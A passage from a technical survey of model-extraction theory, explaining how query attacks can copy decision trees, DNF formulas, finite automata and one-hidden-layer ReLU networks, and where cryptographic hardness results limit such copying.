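In the example, the first round separates the coefficients of sets without x1 from those of sets with x1. To measure the group without x1, the attacker queries pairs with the same x2 and x3 but independent values of x1, and multiplies the two replies. If x2 and x3 are equal, the product is always 1, whatever x1 is. If they differ, the output flips with x1 and the product averages 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the group's weight is 1/2, which matches the 1/4 + 1/4 from the coefficients of x2 and x3. The second round produces four groups of weight 1/4. The third produces eight groups, four of which have weight 0, and this leaves only x2, x3, x1x2 and x1x3, each with weight 1/4. If the tree had 100 more inputs that it never tested, every further round would also produce four groups of weight 1/4 and four of weight 0. The attacker would therefore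 never have to measure more than eight groups at once, even though there would be 2^103 coefficients.

Servedio states the resulting theorem that an attacker can use queries to learn trees with s leaves to error ε on uniformly random inputs in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε. *Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions* (2012) notes that the method also works for trees that test the parity of several bits at each node.

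But the polynomial is large. The average of N products, each +1 or −1, is typically off by about 1/√N, so estimating a weight to within θ² takes about 1/θ⁴ pairs. For a tree with 100 leaves and an error of 1 percent, θ is 1/10,000, and the plain version of the algorithm needs about 10^16 pairs per round. BigML's confidence scores made a far bigger difference than the factor of 50 or 100 that probabilities made for logistic models.

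An attacker can recover a shallow tree exactly from its labels. If the depth is at most d, every Fourier coefficient is a whole multiple of 1/2^d, so the attacker can round good estimates to the exact values. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) reports a method, based on an algorithm by Feldman, that takes about 2^(2d)·log n queries, ignoring smaller factors. A deterministic version of the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm takes about 2^(18d)·log n. At depth 10, that is roughly 10^6·log n queries for the first method and more than 10^54·log n for the second.

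The attack can use inputs close to random examples, so an owner may not be able to detect it by looking for strange inputs. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 1/2^k, so cutting a tree with s leaves off at depth log2(s/ε) changes its output on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Most of the tree's Fourier weight therefore belongs to parities of few bits. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) uses this fact to find those parities with queries that each differ from a random example in only O(log n) bits.

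### Inputs that are not uniform

The Kushilevitz–Mansour guarantee applies to uniformly random bits, and real inputs are rarely uniform. In the experiments on BigML trees, the first path-finding attack produced a copy of the spam tree that matched the original on practically all uniformly random inputs but on only 87 percent of the test emails, because the attack had missed splits that mattered for real emails.

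In 1993 Bshouty gave an exact algorithm for decision trees over bits that makes no assumption about the inputs. Besides labels, it needs equivalence queries, which return a counterexample to any wrong hypothesis. With these queries the single-string function is no longer hard to learn, because the first counterexample to the constant 0 is the secret string. A thief can replace equivalence queries with tests on random inputs from any distribution, and the copy will still have small error on that distribution. The running time remains polynomial in n and s.

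### Why finding a small tree is hard

Neither algorithm produces a tree. Learners based on the Fourier expansion output a list of parities and weights, as *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) points out, and Bshouty's algorithm outputs a formula with three layers of ANDs and ORs. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) gave a reason for this in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*. Even when some tree with s leaves computes the target, and the learner has both queries and random examples from an arbitrary distribution, it is NP-hard to find a tree with at most s leaves whose error on that distribution is below a certain constant.

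Researchers had known since the 1980s that the task is hard from random examples. The standard proof starts from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible. Its target is an OR of the variables for the sets in the best solution. This proof fails with queries because the learner can identify the variables in the OR by setting one variable to 1 at a time, and because nobody could answer the queries without first solving the set cover problem. The new proof needed a target that is easy to evaluate but whose smallest decision tree is hard to find.

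Koch and colleagues build a target function from a graph. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. The target has one input bit per vertex and outputs 1 only if the bits set to 1 are exactly the two ends of an edge. Anyone with a list of the edges can evaluate it. A decision tree for this function can test the vertices of a cover one after another. If all their bits are 0, the output is 0, because every edge has an end in the cover. If the tree finds a 1, it looks for a second 1 among that vertex's neighbours and, if it finds one, checks that all the remaining bits are 0. For a graph with n vertices, m edges and a cover of size k, this tree has at most k + m + mn leaves. If every cover has at least k′ vertices, every tree for the function has at least k′ + m leaves.

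The term mn is too large for us to infer the size of the smallest cover from the size of the smallest tree. Suppose a graph has 100 vertices and 150 edges, and we want to know whether it has a cover of 60 vertices or needs at least 66. If it has a cover of 60, some tree has at most 15,210 leaves. If it needs at least 66, we know only that every tree has at least 216. Koch and colleagues therefore add ℓ further blocks of n input bits, in a way that multiplies every term except mn by ℓ + 1. With ℓ + 1 = 5,000, a cover of 60 gives a tree with at most 5,000·210 + 15,000 = 1,065,000 leaves. If every cover has at least 66 vertices, every tree has at least 5,000·216 = 1,080,000 leaves, so the size of the smallest tree now distinguishes the two cases. In general, distinguishing graphs that have a cover of size k from graphs whose covers are all at least some fixed percentage larger is NP-hard.

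So far this applies only to trees that compute the target exactly. A learner may make errors, and since the unamplified target outputs 1 on only m of its 2^n inputs, the constant 0 is almost always right on uniform inputs. Koch and colleagues solve this with hardness distillation, finding a small set of inputs such that any tree correct on all of them must be large. One part of the set forces the tree to contain a long path, and the other forces the subtrees that branch off this path to have many leaves in total. If the learner's random examples are drawn uniformly from such a set D, any tree with error below 1/|D| must be correct on all of D, and is therefore large. A further argument extends the result to constant error, using the hardness of covering only most of the edges.

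An efficient learner would then let us solve the vertex cover problem. We could answer its queries from the list of edges, draw its examples from the special distribution, and check whether it returns a small, accurate tree.

A slightly larger tree would be just as useful to most people. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that the task stays NP-hard even if the output may have C times as many leaves as necessary, for any constant C. They first prove hardness for trees slightly larger than the minimum, by showing that a small tree with few errors can be repaired into an exact tree that is not much bigger. They then take the parity of r independent copies of the target. This raises the factor by which the tree may exceed the minimum size to the r-th power, so eight copies turn a 10 percent excess into more than a factor of 2.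 This step required a new theorem about how well small trees can approximate such parities.

The result does not rule out an efficient query algorithm that outputs a tree with, say, s² leaves. The best known algorithm for arbitrary distributions, which Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989, uses only random examples. It takes n^O(log s) time and may output a tree with n^O(log s) leaves.

The input distribution matters a great deal. In 2022, Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan gave a query algorithm for uniform inputs that does output a tree of the right size, in time poly(n) · s^O(log log s). This is almost polynomial, since log2 log2 s is only about 4.3 for a million leaves. The algorithm estimates how often flipping each variable changes the output, both on all inputs and on those that reach a given point in the tree, and uses these estimates to choose which variables to test. The hard distribution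 in the 2023 proof concentrates on a few specially chosen inputs.

These limits matter to someone who wants a readable copy, such as an auditor trying to explain a model's decisions, but they don't hinder a thief who only wants predictions. Koch and colleagues prove their 2023 result even for a learner who already has a complete description of the target, as a decision tree that may be larger than necessary. The model's owner would therefore have the same difficulty shrinking it. Path-finding doesn't contradict the theorem, because it reconstructs the owner's tree from the leaf identities and doesn't look for a smaller one.

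### Checking the assumption about the inputs

A thief using an algorithm for uniform inputs might want to know whether the relevant inputs are close enough to uniform. Testing this directly is impractical because it takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. In 2023, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed a weaker requirement called testable learning. The learner receives samples from an unknown distribution and must either output a copy of the target or reject the distribution. It must not reject if the inputs are uniform, and any copy it outputs must have an error within ε of the lowest error any function in the class achieves. The target doesn't have to belong to the class.

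*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) proves that queries help little with this task. If a testable learner with queries runs in time t, a learner with only random examples can achieve the same accuracy on uniform inputs in time polynomial in t. For trees, this removes most of the known advantage of queries. A parity of log2 n bits is a tree with n leaves, and if learning such parities from noisy random examples is as hard as researchers believe, a testable learner's running time must grow as n to a power proportional to log n, even with queries.

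The proof uses the testable learner to decide whether a list of labelled random examples has structure, meaning that the labels come from some tree, or consists of noise, meaning that they are coin flips. In the simplest version, where every tree in the class outputs each label equally often, it works like this:

1. Invent a random function f by flipping a coin for each input, and answer all the learner's queries with f.
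2. Keep only those examples whose label agrees with f, and give these to the learner.
3. If the learner outputs a copy that is wrong on about half of some fresh kept examples, conclude "noise". If it rejects or predicts well, conclude "structure".

When the labels are noise, whether an example is kept doesn't depend on its input, so the kept inputs are still uniform and the learner isn't allowed to reject. But f is random, so the learner can't predict it on fresh inputs. When the labels come from a tree, f agrees with that tree on every kept example, so the learner must either predict well or reject. The queries don't help distinguish the two cases, because the answers are random bits in both. By a 2018 theorem, an efficient test for structure can be turned into an efficient learner from random examples.

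Lange and Qiao also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. An algorithm that uses queries only to estimate averages over large sets of inputs cannot be a polynomial-time testable learner for polynomial-size trees on uniform inputs. Such algorithms include the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm and the 2022 tree-building algorithm.

Queries can still help a learner output an actual decision tree. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives a testable learner that does this with queries, which nobody had achieved without them. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows with a power of the logarithm of the input size. The learner checks only whether functions from a limited class can distinguish the samples from uniform inputs, rather than testing for full uniformity.

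These limits do not protect a tree from theft, because the definition allows for targets that aren't trees. Under that definition, a learner whose copy is wrong on 30 percent of inputs can't tell whether it has failed or whether no tree does better. A thief who knows that the target is a small tree knows that an almost perfect copy exists. The thief can run the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm and compare the copy with the target on random inputs of the relevant kind. If about 460 comparisons all match, the copy's error is below 1 percent with 99 percent confidence. If any differ, the thief can fall back on Bshouty's algorithm.

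## Boolean formulas and regular expressions

A formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, is an OR of ANDs, which are called its terms. Any decision tree with s leaves can be written as a DNF formula with at most s terms, one for each path that ends in a 1, but not every DNF formula with s terms can be written as a tree with s leaves. An attacker with queries can copy a DNF formula in polynomial time if the copy only has to be accurate on uniformly random inputs, but the task is probably intractable if the copy has to be accurate under any input distribution.

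### The harmonic sieve

The Fourier search that copies decision trees can't be applied directly to DNF formulas. For a tree with s leaves, the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients add up to at most s, because every input reaches exactly one leaf. An input can satisfy many terms of a DNF formula at once, so the same bound doesn't hold. For example, the sum is more than a billion for an OR of 50 ANDs, where each AND contains two variables that no other AND uses.

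However, some parity or its negation always predicts the formula slightly better than chance. Write the formula f as +1 when true and −1 when false, and suppose it has s terms and is true on a fraction p of inputs. The constant −1, which is the empty parity with its sign flipped, has a correlation with f (the average of their product) of 1 − 2p. Some term T must also be true on at least a fraction p/s of inputs. Let T equal 1 when true and 0 when false. Since f is +1 whenever T is true, the average of f·T is at least p/s. Like a leaf of a tree, T is an average of parities with plus or minus signs, so at least one of these signed parities has a correlation of p/s or more with f. The larger of 1 − 2p and p/s is always at least 1/(2s + 1), so for a formula with 10 terms, some parity or its negation is right on at least 52.38 percent of inputs.

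Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993), in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, proved that the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm finds such a parity. Jackson's harmonic sieve (journal version 1997) turns this slight advantage into an accurate copy by boosting, a general method for combining many weak predictors:

1. Find a parity that beats chance on uniform inputs.
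2. Give more weight to the inputs that the parities found so far tend to get wrong, and less to the others.
3. Find a parity that beats chance under the new weights. One must exist, because the argument above works for any distribution of inputs.
4. Repeat, then output a majority vote of all the parities.

Step 3 is difficult because the Fourier search only works on uniform inputs. Jackson solves this by moving the weights into the function. If w(x) is the weight of x relative to the uniform distribution, the weighted average of f(x)·χ_S(x) is the ordinary average of w(x)·f(x)·χ_S(x), which is a Fourier coefficient of the product w·f. The attacker knows how w depends on the earlier parities and on f(x), so it can compute w·f at any input with one query to the target. The search takes longer if w·f can be very large, so the sieve needs a boosting method that limits the weights. Some methods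 keep w below 1/ε, where ε is the error the attacker will accept.

The total time is polynomial in n, s and 1/ε. The original version was practical only for small problems, but later versions are faster. The attacker may not need to choose inputs freely. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2005 variant that learns only from a random walk, in which successive inputs differ in at most one bit.

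With independent uniform examples, the best known algorithms are slower. As with the deep leaves of a tree, an attacker can ignore every term with more than log2(s/ε) variables, where s is the number of terms, and lose at most ε in accuracy. For 100 terms and 1 percent error, that leaves only terms of up to 13 variables. Verbeurgt used this in 1990 to learn DNF formulas in quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log(s/ε)). Feldman (2007) called learning DNF from such examples a long-standing challenge, and it is still open whether it can be done in polynomial time.

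### Signed inputs make queries useless

Under other distributions, long terms can matter and queries may not help. Angluin and Kharitonov proved in 1991 (journal version 1995) that, if one-way functions exist, either an efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas from random examples alone, or no efficient algorithm learns them even with queries. One-way functions here are functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-size circuits can invert.

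One-way functions make digital signatures possible. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature y for any message x, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In a secure scheme, nobody without the secret key can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after obtaining signatures for many other messages of their choice.

The argument is easiest to follow for CNF formulas, which are ANDs of ORs. The negation of a DNF formula is a CNF formula, so a learner for one class also learns the other if we flip the labels. Take any CNF formula φ on inputs x, and build a larger formula φ′ on inputs (x, y, z). It outputs 1 only if all of the following are true:

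- φ(x) = 1.
- y is a valid signature for x.
- z is a complete record of the calculation that checks the signature.

The record z is needed because a short CNF formula can't check a signature without it. Each step of the recorded calculation involves only a few bits, so a few clauses can check it. φ′ is the AND of φ and all these clauses, and is only polynomially larger than φ.

Now suppose an efficient learner with queries can copy every such φ′. We can use it to learn φ from random examples alone. We generate our own pair of keys, and for each random example of φ we sign x, write out the record z, and pass (x, y, z) to the learner with the original label. When the learner makes a query, there are three cases:

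- If the signature or the record is invalid, the correct reply is 0.
- If both are valid and x is one of the examples we signed, we repeat its label.
- If both are valid and x is new, we don't know the reply, but the learner has forged a signature.

Since forgeries almost never happen, we can answer the learner's queries without querying φ. The learner's predictions for signed inputs then give us predictions for φ. Angluin and Kharitonov run the learner with an error of at most 1/8. If our predictions for φ were wrong more than a quarter of the time, the learner would have to forge signatures with probability at least 1/8. They turn such a learner into a forging circuit by building in the formula and distribution for which the predictions fail, which is why the assumption concerns circuits.

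The harmonic sieve easily learns φ′ under the uniform distribution, because a uniformly random string almost never contains a valid signature. The constant 0 therefore agrees with φ′ on almost all strings, but it may be useless on signed inputs.

### Is DNF hard from random examples?

The theorem leaves open which of its two alternatives is true, so a hardness result with queries also needs evidence that random examples are not enough. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2016) gave such evidence for when the number of terms grows faster than log n, assuming that no efficient algorithm can certify that typical random constraint formulas have no solution. Daniely and Vardi (2021) and Applebaum and colleagues (2025) proved hardness for any number of terms that grows with n, however slowly. The 2021 proof assumes the existence of local pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a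 longer string that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. The 2025 proof assumes that LPN is hard even when each parity involves only a few bits. The clause-deletion method runs in polynomial time for a constant number of terms, so these results leave almost no gap between the easy and hard cases.

Queries do help with short formulas. Under any distribution, query algorithms can learn a formula with s terms over n variables in time polynomial in n and 2^s, which is polynomial in n when the formula has log n terms. Under the 2021 and 2025 assumptions, random examples are not enough to learn such formulas in polynomial time. This doesn't contradict Angluin and Kharitonov, because checking a signature adds many terms to the formula. Queries also make DNF formulas without negations easy to learn, however many terms they have. The attacker starts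 from an input with output 1, changes each 1 to 0 in turn, and undoes any change that makes the output 0. The remaining 1s are exactly the variables of one term.

The fastest known algorithm for general DNF formulas under arbitrary distributions uses only random examples. In 2004 Klivans and Servedio showed that any formula with s terms is the sign of a polynomial of degree n^(1/3)·log s, ignoring smaller factors. Linear programming can find such a polynomial in time 2^Õ(n^(1/3) log s). The method can't do much better, because in 1968 Minsky and Papert found a formula with n^(1/3) terms that needs a degree of about n^(1/3).

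Alman and colleagues recently made progress with a query attack that starts from an input with output 1 and takes a random walk, flipping random bits and using a query each time to make sure the output is still 1. If the walk stays within one term, that term's bits never change and all the others become random. With a thousand variables, about 20 walks are enough to tell the term's bits from the others. But terms can overlap, and the walk may move between them. They prove that from any starting point the walk still has a reasonable chance of mixing quickly within some group of terms. This gives a list of (ns)^O(log(ns)) candidates that, with 99 percent probability, contains a real term of the formula.

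The relevant inputs might rarely satisfy that term, so finding it is not the same as copying the formula. But when all terms have the same number of variables, Alman and colleagues obtain an accurate copy in quasi-polynomial time.

### Regular expressions and finite automata

A regular expression is a pattern for strings, built from single symbols by concatenation, choice between alternatives (written |), and repetition any number of times (written *). Programmers use regular expressions to search text and check its format. A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Every regular expression has an equivalent automaton and vice versa, but one can be exponentially larger than the other. For example, a short expression can require that the 20th symbol from the end of a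 binary string be a 1, but an equivalent automaton needs about a million states because its state must record the last 20 symbols.

These differences in size affect how hard the two are to steal. Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions*, proved the results for regular expressions in this table, where "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under the assumptions discussed below:

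| Model class | Random examples, uniform inputs | Queries, uniform inputs | Queries, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Plain regular expressions | Hard | Open | Hard |
| Regular expressions with intersection or complement | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The hardness for arbitrary distributions follows from DNF. Writing a dot for (0|1), the formula (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND NOT x4) OR x5 becomes the expression

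11... | ..10. | ....1

A DNF formula with s terms on n variables thus becomes a regular expression of length about s·n, so an efficient attack on regular expressions would also work on DNF formulas. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which the signature argument requires, and that any one of the three assumptions under which DNF is hard to learn from random examples holds. It applies even to expressions much shorter than the strings they match.

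This route doesn't work under the uniform distribution, because the harmonic sieve learns DNF. For random examples, Attias and colleagues instead use local pseudorandom generators directly to show that no efficient learner can beat guessing by any fixed margin, even for expressions without repetition. For queries, they need expressions that also allow intersection (matching two patterns at once) or complement (not matching a pattern). Such expressions can represent any Boolean formula with a modest increase in length. Kharitonov proved in 1993 that, with queries and uniform inputs, Boolean formulas are hard to predict even slightly better than chance if breaking RSA encryption or one of two related number-theoretic problems is hard. Nobody knows whether expressions without these operators are also hard in this setting.

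By contrast, an attacker who can also test guesses can recover an automaton exactly. Angluin's 1987 algorithm uses the fact that two strings lead to different states if adding the same ending to both can produce different replies. If no ending does, the states are interchangeable. The attacker keeps a list of starting strings and a list of endings, and queries every combination. Starting strings with different rows of replies must lead to different states. The attacker then extends each starting string by one symbol. If the extended string has a new row, it leads to a new state. Otherwise, it leads to the known state with the same row. When no new rows appear, the attacker has a complete automaton to test.

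Suppose the target accepts strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3. With only the empty ending, the attacker sees that the empty string is accepted and that 1, 10 and 11 are rejected, so it guesses a two-state automaton that rejects every string containing a 1. The test returns the counterexample 111. In this guess, 1 and 11 lead to the same state, but appending a 1 to each gives 11, which the target rejects, and 111, which it accepts. Adding 1 as an ending therefore gives 11 its own row, and the next guess has three states and is correct.

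Every wrong guess reveals at least one more state, so the attacker makes at most m − 1 wrong guesses when learning an automaton with m states. A refinement by Rivest and Schapire uses binary search to find the useful ending in each counterexample. With it, about 2m² + m·log2 n queries are enough for strings of up to n bits, or about 21,000 queries for 100 states and 1,000 bits.

The tests are necessary for exact recovery, because a small automaton can accept one secret string and reject all others. As with Bshouty's algorithm for trees, random examples can replace the tests if an approximate copy is enough. Kearns and Valiant proved, under the same number-theoretic assumptions, that even an approximate copy is hard to find without queries.

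The signature argument fails for a single small automaton because checking a signature means comparing distant parts of a string, which takes more memory than the automaton has. Many small automata can check a signature together if each checks one part and the string passes only if all of them accept. Angluin and Kharitonov proved that such combinations are hard to learn with queries, again under number-theoretic assumptions.

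### Inputs an attacker cannot make

The signature argument works only if the attacker can't produce the inputs of interest. Most prediction services don't meet this condition, because customers must be able to submit their own inputs, and anyone can write an email to test a spam filter or take a photograph to test an image classifier. In 1991, Angluin and Kharitonov noted this limit and left open whether queries help with DNF when the learner can generate inputs from the relevant distribution.

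A service could come closer to meeting the condition by accepting only data signed by a trusted device, such as a medical scanner. But a customer who can put any object in the scanner can still get signed inputs of their choice. The device would have to limit what it signs as well as prevent later tampering.

Refusing some queries can protect a model that is normally easy to steal. If we write an input many times in a row, a small automaton can use each copy for another pass over the same data, which lets it compute functions far too complex for a single pass. Angluin's algorithm can still learn the automaton, but it may need to query strings whose copies don't match. If the service rejects those strings, learning the automaton becomes hard under the same number-theoretic assumptions. Such restrictions don't protect classes that are easy to learn from random examples, such as logistic models.

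## ReLU networks with one hidden layer

A ReLU network with one hidden layer adds up k units, each of which outputs zero on one side of a boundary and changes linearly on the other. Writing r(t) for max(0, t), the network computes

f(x) = u1·r(w1·x + b1) + … + uk·r(wk·x + bk)

Each unit has d input weights w, a bias b and an output weight u. We can take every u to be +1 or −1, because multiplying w and b by |u| instead leaves the output unchanged. An attacker with queries can copy such a network in polynomial time, and exactly if the weights avoid certain coincidences. Copying it from random examples seems much harder, although a result from October 2026 narrows the gap.

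### Finding the units along a line

A unit's boundary is the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0. Away from all the boundaries the network is linear. A straight line through the input space crosses each boundary once, unless the two are parallel, so the output along the line consists of straight pieces that meet at up to k critical points. At each critical point one unit switches between zero and active. Take the network

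f(x1, x2) = r(2x1 + x2 − 1) − r(−x1 + 3x2 + 2)

and the line on which x2 = 0 and x1 = t:

| Stretch of the line | Output | Gradient of the network there |
|---|---|---|
| t below 0.5 | t − 2 | (1, −3) |
| t from 0.5 to 2 | 3t − 3 | (3, −2) |
| t above 2 | 2t − 1 | (2, 1) |

An attacker who knows none of this can recover both units as follows:

1. Find the leftmost critical point by binary search. Two nearby queries show which straight piece a point lies on. The attacker compares the left end of a long interval with its midpoint, keeps the left half if they lie on different pieces and the right half otherwise, and repeats. When the interval is too short to contain two critical points, the attacker extends the pieces at its two ends until they meet. Here t − 2 and 3t − 3 meet at exactly t = 0.5. The attacker then searches to the right of this point for the next one.
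2. Measure the gradient on each side of the critical point by finite differencing. The attacker queries one point and then d more, each shifted slightly along one coordinate, and divides the changes in output by the size of the shift.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The other units contribute the same amount on both sides and cancel out, which leaves the weights of the unit that switched, up to sign. At t = 0.5 the difference is (3, −2) − (1, −3) = (2, 1), and at t = 2 it is (−1, 3).
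4. Work out the bias from the fact that w·x + b = 0 at the critical point. If the slope increases there, u is +1, and if it decreases, u is −1.

Baum used a similar geometric idea in 1991 for networks of threshold units, and the exact attack of Jagielski and colleagues also searches for critical points.

### Which side is active

These steps don't show on which side of its boundary a unit is active. The function r(t) has slope 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, while r(−t) has slope −1 to the left and 0 to the right. Both slopes increase by 1 at zero. The second unit in the example could therefore be −r(−x1 + 3x2 + 2) or −r(x1 − 3x2 − 2). With k units there are 2^k combinations, and some attacks on trained networks try them all.

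Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, avoid this search with the identity

t = r(t) − r(−t)

If the attacker is wrong about which side of its hyperplane a unit is active on, the unit changes only by a linear function plus a constant. The attacker can therefore choose a side for each unit arbitrarily, subtract the resulting units from the target, and recover the remaining linear function and constant with d + 1 queries.

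Suppose the attacker in the example chooses r(2x1 + x2 − 1) − r(x1 − 3x2 − 2). At (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the target outputs −2, 0 and −5, and these two units output 0, 1 and 0. The differences are −2, −1 and −5, so the missing part is x1 − 3x2 − 2. Adding it makes the copy agree with the target on every input. If the copy has to be a plain ReLU network, the attacker can use the same identity to write the missing part as two more units.

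The missing part is the sum of u·(w·x + b) over all the units whose sides the attacker has wrong, so it also contains information about the correct sides. Here it matches the second unit alone. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the attacker can use linear algebra to find which units belong to the sum. With more units than inputs, finding them becomes a version of the NP-complete subset-sum problem. Daniely and Granot's method works for any number of units because it does not need to solve that problem.

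### Three guarantees

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gave an earlier exact algorithm for bias-free networks whose weight vectors are linearly independent. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) covers every network with one hidden layer but produces only an approximate copy. In the table, δ is the probability of failure and γ measures how far the weights are from a coincidence.

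| Algorithm | Assumptions | Copy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | No biases, independent weight vectors (so k ≤ d) | Exact | O(dk·log(k/δ)) |
| Daniely and Granot | General position, any k | Exact | O(dk + k·log(1/γ)) |
| Chen and colleagues | Weight vectors of length at most R, biases at most B | Average squared error at most ε on Gaussian inputs | Polynomial in d, k, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ) |

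Milli and colleagues need the weight vectors to be linearly independent for the binary search as well as for the signs. The gradient at any point is the sum of u·w over the active units. If the vectors are independent, different sets of active units always give different gradients, so two points with the same gradient have the same active units and no critical point between them.

The search also needs critical points that are neither too far away nor too close together. On a random line, a unit's critical point is more than L from the starting point with probability at most 2/(πL). For 100 units with nearly perpendicular weight vectors, the bounds of Milli and colleagues imply that, with 98 percent probability, all the critical points lie within 10,000 of the starting point and no two are closer together than about 3·10^−10. The search can then isolate each one by halving the interval about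 46 times.

General position, as Daniely and Granot define it, means the weights avoid several coincidences by a margin of at least γ. Along the first coordinate axis, where they search, the network's critical points must be at least γ apart and at most 1/γ from the origin, and no two of its linear pieces may lie on the same straight line. No boundary may be too nearly parallel to an axis or to another boundary. For a network with 784 inputs (the pixels of a small image of a digit), 100 hidden units and γ = 10^−6, measuring the gradients takes 100 · 2 · 785 = 157,000 queries, and the searches take only about 8,000 more. At Amazon's 2016 price for simpler models, these queries would cost about $17. No method could use far fewer queries, because about dk numbers specify the network and each reply is a single number.

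If the weights come from a continuous distribution, the network is in general position for some γ with probability 1. Daniely and Granot argue that trained networks are likely to meet this condition because training starts from random weights, but they warn that pruning, which sets some weights to zero, can break it. They also prove that adding a random number between −2^−d and 2^−d to each weight is almost certain to put any network in general position, with log(1/γ) polynomial in d and the logarithm of the network's size. But γ may then be exponentially small, and the attacker would need replies with enough digits to detect differences that small.

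All three theorems assume exact numerical replies. If the outputs are around 1 and have 16 digits, a step of 10^−8 gives each slope to within about 10^−8. If the owner rounds the outputs to three decimals, even a step of 0.1 gives each slope to within 0.01, and a step that long may cross other boundaries. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding the right kind of noise to the replies might make the problem provably hard, but they do not prove this.

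An owner can also make theft easier by explaining predictions. One common explanation of an image classifier's decision is a saliency map, which in its simplest form is the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. If a service returns this gradient, the attacker doesn't have to estimate it by finite differences, and Milli and colleagues' algorithm needs only O(k·log(k/δ)) queries. In experiments, they also trained a copy to match the target's outputs and gradients. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer, using the gradients reduced the number of queries about a hundredfold. Averaging each gradient over several noisy versions of the input, a common way to make saliency maps clearer, offered practically no protection.

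### A bump that binary search misses

Chen and colleagues use a small example to show why binary search fails on arbitrary networks. Consider a network with one input and three hidden units:

f(x) = r(x − a) + r(x − a − w) − r(2x − 2a − w)

Here w is the width of the interval where the output is nonzero. To the left of a, all three units output zero. Between a and a + w/2, only the first is active, and the output rises with slope 1 to a height of w/2. At a + w/2 the third unit switches on and changes the slope to 1 − 2 = −1, so the output falls back to zero at a + w. There the second unit switches on and makes the slope 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays at zero.

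If an attacker compares the slopes at the two ends and the midpoint of a long interval, all three are almost certainly zero, so the attacker can't tell which half contains the bump. An interval of length 1 has room for 1/w non-overlapping bumps of width w, and as with Angluin's single-string functions, each reply of zero rules out only one of them. For w = 0.001, the attacker therefore needs about 1,000 queries in the worst case, whereas binary search would need about ten if it worked here.

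A thief who wants only approximate predictions can ignore a narrow bump. If a bump of width w is near the origin, the average of f² under a standard Gaussian is about w³/30, which is 3·10^−11 for w = 0.001. Missing the bump therefore causes a mean squared error of ε or more only if the bump is at least about (30ε)^(1/3) wide. Finding a bump of that width takes on the order of ε^(−1/3) queries, or about 32 for ε = 10^−6 and 3,200 for ε = 10^−12. For a linear classifier, the number of queries grows only with log(1/ε).

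Multiplying the whole function by w^(−3/2) makes the bump's average squared output about 1/30 however narrow the bump is, so an accurate copy must include it. Finding it still takes 1/w queries. The number of queries therefore cannot depend only on ε and the typical size of the output, which is why Chen and colleagues' bound also includes the size of the weights.

The bump does not contradict Daniely and Granot's theorem, because the theorem assumes general position, which rules out a bump whose two sides lie on the same straight line. Changing the 2 in the third unit to 2 + η, for a tiny η, gives the right-hand side a slope of −η, and binary search then works in principle. If η is 10^−20, however, a computer that calculates with 16 digits will still return zero on both sides. The attack in the exact theorem needs few queries because it assumes that the attacker can detect a slope that small.

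Bumps hinder the attacker less in networks with one hidden layer than in deeper ones. The construction by Jagielski and colleagues needs a second hidden layer to confine the bump's nonzero region in every coordinate at once. With one hidden layer, a unit's boundary extends across the whole input space, so almost any line crosses it. When inputs have many coordinates, the bump becomes a ridge of width w, which the attacker can find by searching along a single line.

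### Clusters of nearly equal units

In a network with many units, some critical points may lie extremely close together. No bounded number of queries can separate them in every case, so Chen and colleagues don't try to recover every unit. Instead of binary search, they use a grid:

1. Choose a random line and divide a long stretch of it into short intervals of equal length.
2. Measure the gradient and the intercept of the straight piece at the midpoint of each interval.
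3. Subtract these measurements for every pair of intervals. Each difference defines a candidate unit.
4. Query random Gaussian inputs and use linear regression to find the combination of candidates, plus a linear function, that best fits the replies.

If a critical point is well separated from the others, the intervals immediately on either side of it lie on neighbouring pieces, and subtracting one piece's function from the other's gives the unit, up to sign. Candidate units that match nothing in the network are harmless, because the regression can give them zero weight.

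The proof must show that the candidates suffice even when critical points are close together. Chen and colleagues first prove that two critical points on a random line are very unlikely to be close unless their units have almost the same boundary. For nearly all inputs, a group of units with close critical points therefore behaves like one linear function on one side of a shared boundary and another on the other side, which a single bend can approximate.

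For example, 3r(x − 0.0001) − 2r(x) has two critical points 0.0001 apart. The function equals 0 to the left of both and x − 0.0003 to the right of both. Subtracting the left expression from the right one gives the candidate r(x − 0.0003), which differs from the original function by at most 0.0002. In general, the proof replaces each cluster with at most two units that share a boundary and are active on opposite sides of it.

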